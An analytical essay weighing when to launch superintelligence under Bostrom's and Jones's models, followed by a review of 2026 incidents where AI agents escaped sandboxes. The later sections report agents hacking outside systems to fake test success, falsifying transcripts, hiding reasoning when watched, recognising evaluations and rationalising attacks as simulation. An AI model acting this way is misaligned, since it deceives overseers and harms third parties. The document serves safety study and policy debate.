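The 97% threshold in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* comes from a simple test of whether people would live longer on average with an immediate launch than with none. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises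 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the life superintelligence could give people is 35 times as long as the one they would be risking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. The high threshold also depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

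Even when a launch passes this test, waiting can be better. At a risk of 90%, launching now would give people 140 years of life on average. Waiting ten years while safety work lowered the risk by 10% a year would raise the average to about 760.

### The best date for people alive today

To find the best date, Bostrom maximises the expected remaining life of existing people. The solution is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

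where

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait;
- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today;
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk (if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*));
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

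If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and its natural logarithm is about 0.987. Dividing that by *r* gives a wait of about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had about a four-in-five chance of saving them, so the gain and the loss are almost equal.

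The initial risk determines how long people should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, whether the risk began at 20% or 80%. Anyone who puts today's risk below 19% should therefore want a launch as soon as possible. Kokotajlo estimates a 10% to 30% risk of extinction from misaligned AI. Under the formula, the wait would be zero at 10% and four and a half years at 30%.

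Very fast and very slow safety research both favor a shorter wait. If the 50% risk halved every year, the best wait would be only 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If it fell by 1% a year, launching at once would be best in this version of the model, because waiting would achieve too little.

However, the formula exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom uses a constant rate that matches an average of 40 remaining years, which puts too many deaths in the early years because most people alive today will die several decades from now. If superintelligence could restore the old to youth, as he assumes, people who survive the delay would lose little by growing older.

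At the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years and a risk at launch of about 6%. The death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait in this example is between 9 and 20 years. With this correction, Kokotajlo's whole range is above the risk at which existing people should want an immediate launch.

### The best date for humanity's survival

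Now suppose the aim is only that humanity survives. In 2021 Binder published a simple model of this choice, which Bostrom cites as earlier work. The following calculation is an illustration in the spirit of that model. If *m* is the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m* + *r*)/*m*].

If *m* is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, as before, the best wait is about 38 years. The risk at launch is then about 0.9%.

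The table compares three launch dates, using Bostrom's death rates for existing people.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Existing people who die first | Average remaining life of existing people | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | None | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 61% | 565 years | 95% |

In this model, existing people would do better if advanced AI were launched today with a 50% chance of success than if it were delayed until the date that is best for humanity. More realistic death rates would reduce this conflict between their interests and humanity's, but not eliminate it.

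The 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other dangers is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At 1%, the best wait would fall to about 17 years and the risk at launch would be about 9%. A government that considered only its own survival could go wrong for the same reason. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it might accept nine times the launch risk that would be best for humanity.

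A safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, so building one sooner might lower the total risk. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In that model, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. But people gain this protection only if they survive the launch. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, launching a year earlier avoids about a tenth of a percentage point of risk. If hurrying makes the launch itself riskier by more than that, it raises the total risk.

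### Whether people who don't yet exist should count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had already assessed delay from an impersonal view, which includes future people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

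Bostrom concluded that this argument favours safety whenever safety conflicts with speed, although it seems to be an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people's choices might realistically delay settlement by years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reasoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, people have little reason to launch after 38 years rather than 380, except that waiting is itself dangerous.

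The same essay explains why someone with a person-affecting view might disagree. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, not because it prevents new ones. If nobody alive today would live to see the settlement of space, extinction would mean each person lost about 40 years of life on average, a very large disaster but one comparable to world poverty or disease. If some people now alive could live long enough to benefit, they would have far more to lose from extinction, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died. They would have to balance these two risks, as Bostrom's 2026 formula does.

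The view that only existing people count ignores people who will almost certainly be born, and there is good reason to doubt it. *Astronomical Waste* explains that a policy changes which people are born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs. Almost everyone born after a delay would therefore not have existed without it, so the delay makes almost none of them better or worse off. But the same reasoning would excuse a policy that ruined the climate for everyone born in two centuries' time.

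In the table, if the launch moves from year 9.4 to year 38, existing people lose about 345 years each on average, and humanity's chance of survival rises by about 15 percentage points. The later date is better if the lives of future people are worth more in total than about 2,300 years for each person alive now. A population of ten billion would live that many years in total in less than 2,000 years. Someone who gives future people only a hundredth of the weight of existing people would still prefer the later date if humanity could expect to last about 190,000 years.

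Humanity might not last that long. Harris writes in *Summary*, an outline of a paper by Thorstad, that the case for reducing extinction risk is stronger when that risk is low. If humanity faced a 20% risk every century, it could expect to last only about five centuries, so surviving one danger would save much less. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's ten million years, but it is much weaker if a safe superintelligence would remove most of the other dangers. Advocates of acceleration usually expect that it would, so they cannot easily use Thorstad's argument to dismiss future generations.

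### What extra wealth and longer lives are worth

Delay would also postpone wealth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for that wealth. The first model in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), assumes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of ending the world.

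Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. People have more to lose by dying as they get richer, so in his model they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. At that point, 10% growth no longer makes up for a 1% chance of losing everything.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is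 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

In a second model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits, including a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
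|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction wealth can bring. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". People are trading some chance of survival now for a better chance later, and that gain does not shrink as they get richer.

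The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. If weaker AI provided most of the medical gains, as in Plan A, then under Jones's model the extra wealth superintelligence could bring would justify very little risk.

Unlike Bostrom's formula, Jones's calculation includes people who will be born later. Without medical gains, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% with infinite consumption and a γ of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

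This finding and *Astronomical Waste* address different questions, so they need not conflict. In Jones's model, people must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it deprives all later generations of longer lives. If people could instead wait thirty years for a safer system, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024). In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and, using improved code, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

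### Would the 97% test approve of killing 97% of people?

Jones also points out that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse. Bostrom's test doesn't distinguish between the two either, and he says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill.

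One reader concluded from this footnote that the test would approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The reader expected almost everyone to find this horrible. But for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because if 3% were sure to survive, they could have descendants.

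Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. The test shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models include considerations that the test leaves out. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself.

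His reply about the 97% is fair, but the objection does not depend on that number. The reader pointed out that if an initial risk of 50% fell by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model would be when the risk reached 32%, which is equivalent in the model to killing about a third of humanity for certain. The outcomes of extinction are equal only because everyone is dead. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is a better defense for a government that declines to stop AI than for a company that launches it.

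### How discounting, age and poverty change the answer

Bostrom extends the timing formula to account for impatience, a better life after launch, and the declining value of each extra year. The table shows how these factors affect the earlier example, in which a 50% risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better than now | 9.4 years | 19% |
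| 3% discounting, life no better than now | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, but each extra year counts for less | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |

Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If life after the launch is no better than now, discounting makes the extra centuries less attractive, so people should wait longer for safety. If life would be much better, impatient people want it sooner. But even if it would be infinitely good, the best wait in this example would still be about three and a half years, because rushing would lower the chance of ever having that life.

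The declining value of extra years reflects a common reluctance to gamble with one's life. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom takes his estimate of this reluctance from health economics, and it is fairly mild. People who were much more reluctant to gamble would want a longer wait.

Age makes a larger difference, so no single launch date can suit everyone. Under the basic formula, the best choice for someone with ten years left is to wait about four months and launch at a risk of 48%. For someone with 60 years left, it is to wait almost 13 years and launch at a risk of 13%. Young people could reasonably wait even longer than that. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting adds almost nothing to their risk of dying until middle age.

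Poorer people also have more reason to want advanced AI early, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In Jones's first model with a γ of 2, the average American should reject an AI that offers 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk of extinction. Someone who consumes half as much should accept it, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption to them.

Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should aim for an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have fewer years left than people in rich countries. But the argument depends on who counts as badly off. If a full life is about 70 years, the young are most at risk of missing out on one, and they benefit from a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years after 70 seem less valuable mainly due to illness and isolation,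 which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The people who decide when to launch may not share the interests of the old and the poor. Bostrom worries that if decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, each new group could find its own reasons to postpone the launch. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single project or an international body controlled the date. Leaders who want glory or profit might instead launch earlier than is good for almost everyone else.

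An early launch helps poor people only if they receive the treatments, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor person has a 50% chance of receiving them after a safe launch, and that five years of negotiation would raise it to 60%. By Bostrom's figures, the delay would raise that person's life expectancy from 720 years to about 760, after allowing for the risk of dying during the wait. The delay would therefore benefit that person even if it did not make AI safer.

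## Have controlled conditions held in practice?

An early launch benefits people only if they survive it, so the case for acceleration needs Premise 3, that controlled conditions can keep the danger low enough. This requires test environments that AI cannot escape, tests that expose dangerous systems, and developers who stop when a test goes badly. In 2026 problems arose with all three. AI systems from four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, halted some of their work.

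### Isolation

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it break-in tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no open connection to the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on one such test, ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

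The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also did not examine OpenAI's plans for repairs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fake success, but they had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not raise their results. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production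 servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

As far as the investigators could tell, the only purpose of all this effort was to cheat on a test. That is partly reassuring, but it also means that isolation can fail even when an AI has none of the hidden long-term aims that Häggström and Kokotajlo fear.

Anthropic describes four incidents in tests that were never cut off from the internet, because the outside partner that built them had left a connection open by mistake. The company's Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other people's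 accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic re-ran that episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not notice it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million found no other case as severe. In August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in, and in September Google reported that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

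These failures do not prove that isolation is impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic had left off many of the safeguards they use in released products to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs for misbehaviour, but not these tests. It believes the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

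An advocate of acceleration can therefore answer that many of the controls already existed and needed wider use, and that OpenAI could improve the rest within weeks. But controlled conditions most need to work during the most dangerous stages of development, and testing an unreleased model without its usual restraints is one of them.

OpenAI's repairs were not completely effective either. In September another of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents attack its strengthened environments. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It fixed the flaws and said that the agents had found no easy way to escape while hiding their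 activity from its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

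### Tests that a model can recognise

OpenAI built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed security systems nearby as bait, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, attacked them in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

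That looks like a large improvement, but Astra may have known it was being tested. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that safety researchers found Astra could tell about half the time. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

How much this weakens the result depends on which tests Astra recognised. Suppose a model takes the bait 56% of the time when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a random half of the tests, it will take the bait in 28% of all tests. It then has only about a 4% chance of passing ten in a row, so repeated testing would soon expose it. But if it recognises every test of this kind, even ten thousand clean results would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bait placed beside a well-known benchmark is probably easier to recognise than most tests.

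Researchers also read a model's "chain of thought", the log in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. These logs were very useful to them in the July attack, where some agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds and then continued. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, replacing the records of some commands, but they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer and apparently did not expect it to read that reasoning.

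Other evidence is less encouraging. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their logs. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how taking a model's log at face value can lead to the wrong conclusion. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It withdrew that judgement after researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence without the preceding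 events, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Some of the company's newer monitors, which read reasoning logs afterwards, would have missed the incident because they also accepted Mythos 5's explanation. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A developer can therefore get some protection by monitoring a model's actions as well as what it writes, but only if the monitor can recognise a harmful action.

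Audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time. In replays of the original incident, the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. The replays were in fact simulated, so the result does not establish how the models would act in the real world.

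OpenAI's bait test and Anthropic's new exercise both re-create past accidents. They can show whether developers have fixed a known fault, but a more capable system may fail in a way nobody has thought to test.

### What capable AI adds to safety

The best reply to this record is that capable AI also helps make AI safer, as one would expect from Bostrom's safety windfall. During a pause of only 11 days, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's defences. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, so fixing it protects people far beyond OpenAI.

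Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Claude is also helping the company write secure replacements for outside suppliers' software. Extra alignment training exercises reduced biased reasoning in a test that Anthropic had kept separate from the training.

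These are real gains, but most are in computer security, where success is unusually easy to check, as when testing whether an agent can get out of a sandbox. Nobody has such a clear check on a model's aims, and an AI that finds thousands of software flaws may help much less in judging whether its successor is trustworthy. The 18,000 repairs are also a sign of how vulnerable the systems had been, and nobody knows how many flaws remain.

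The gains came from models that already existed, and some came while the companies were holding back other work. They support Amodei's claim that researchers still have much to learn from current systems. They are weaker evidence for hurrying to AGI, because a company can look for flaws with the model it has, without building a more powerful one.

Safety work also takes resources away from development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This gives a company under pressure from rivals a reason to monitor less.

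### When development outruns checking

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks in these environments and receive rewards for success, so a faulty environment can reward cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. It suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the later incidents.

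Its researchers tested the danger by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much.

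OpenAI found something similar during one training run. Its agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools did not work, and sometimes received rewards for it. Cheating in training is unlikely to explain every failure, as Anthropic stresses. But the experiment makes it plausible that a company which adds training tasks faster than it can check them will get a more dangerous model and have less time to examine it.

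### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. The table draws on the companies' own accounts and press reports, including Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. All dates are in 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Discarded part of a training run after signs of cheating | Three days of training lost | Resumed from an earlier version of the model |
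| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Ended |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
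| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Halted |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed until January |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days | Introduced as an experiment |

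Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines.

OpenAI's slowing of Astra is the best example of a test leading to a stop. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Astra had played no part in the July attack, so OpenAI was reacting to its own evaluations rather than to harm the model had done. OpenAI similarly halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

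On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed at the critical level, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities. These decisions are less impressive than what came before because OpenAI had set the threshold, graded the model and judged the safeguards itself.

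The stops that had ended by December lasted at most about six weeks, compared with 1.3 years in Bostrom's main example. They also covered only part of each company's work. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length is a considerable commercial sacrifice, but it gives little time for safety research.

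METR found that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At this doubled pace, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. It is delaying only the initial training of one model, while other research continues. That helps to explain why Lifland expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

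### Promises to stop

The companies' written promises were getting weaker even as they stopped more often. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Rodriguez describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety policy that allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

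The OpenAI clause has a defensible purpose, since one company's restraint may protect nobody if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system. But the clause also gives companies a reason to lower their standards when their least careful competitor does, and controlled conditions are supposed to withstand that kind of race.

In 2026 the companies behaved better than these policies required. Anthropic stopped some training even after dropping its promise to do so. In mid-August it had argued that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated that position as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public. OpenAI was by then rewriting its safety policy.

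Companies can easily abandon good behaviour that no binding rule requires. Both companies say they would accept further delays for safety, but Business Standard points out that neither has clearly defined when a system becomes too capable to deploy. Without such a definition, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its word or predict whether it would stop if a rival were about to overtake it.

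Outside evaluators make it somewhat easier to check whether controlled conditions have held. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR can report a broken promise or a fault the company missed, but it has no power to halt a training run.

### How late the brakes came

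In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused a service to fail. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let testing resume, without understanding what the message board meant for containment.

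By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Three days later, on 11 July, they were running code on Hugging Face's servers, a serious breach. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had finished. OpenAI did not receive the alert that led it to uncover the attack until 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. It then began stopping the tests.

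Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its automatic monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. People will make such mistakes more often as the number of warnings grows. Faster development also leaves less time to correct them.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. In September it contained a model's limited escape and then paused training, a much better response than in July.

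This improvement supports one part of the case for acceleration, because OpenAI learned something it had not foreseen from the failure of a real system, as advocates of staged release expect. But such learning depends on failures that people can survive and trace. In July the agents left readable logs, and their scheme was aimed at a test score. The Hugging Face breach subsided before OpenAI had recognised it, so the damage was limited more by what the agents were trying to do than by anyone's ability to stop them.

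OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, fears that it "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI had another, smaller escape within three months. Still, a more capable system could do lasting damage in the time it took people to notice these agents. The controls of 2026 were good enough for systems whose mistakes people could repair, but acceleration towards superintelligence would require controls that work before the first serious breach.
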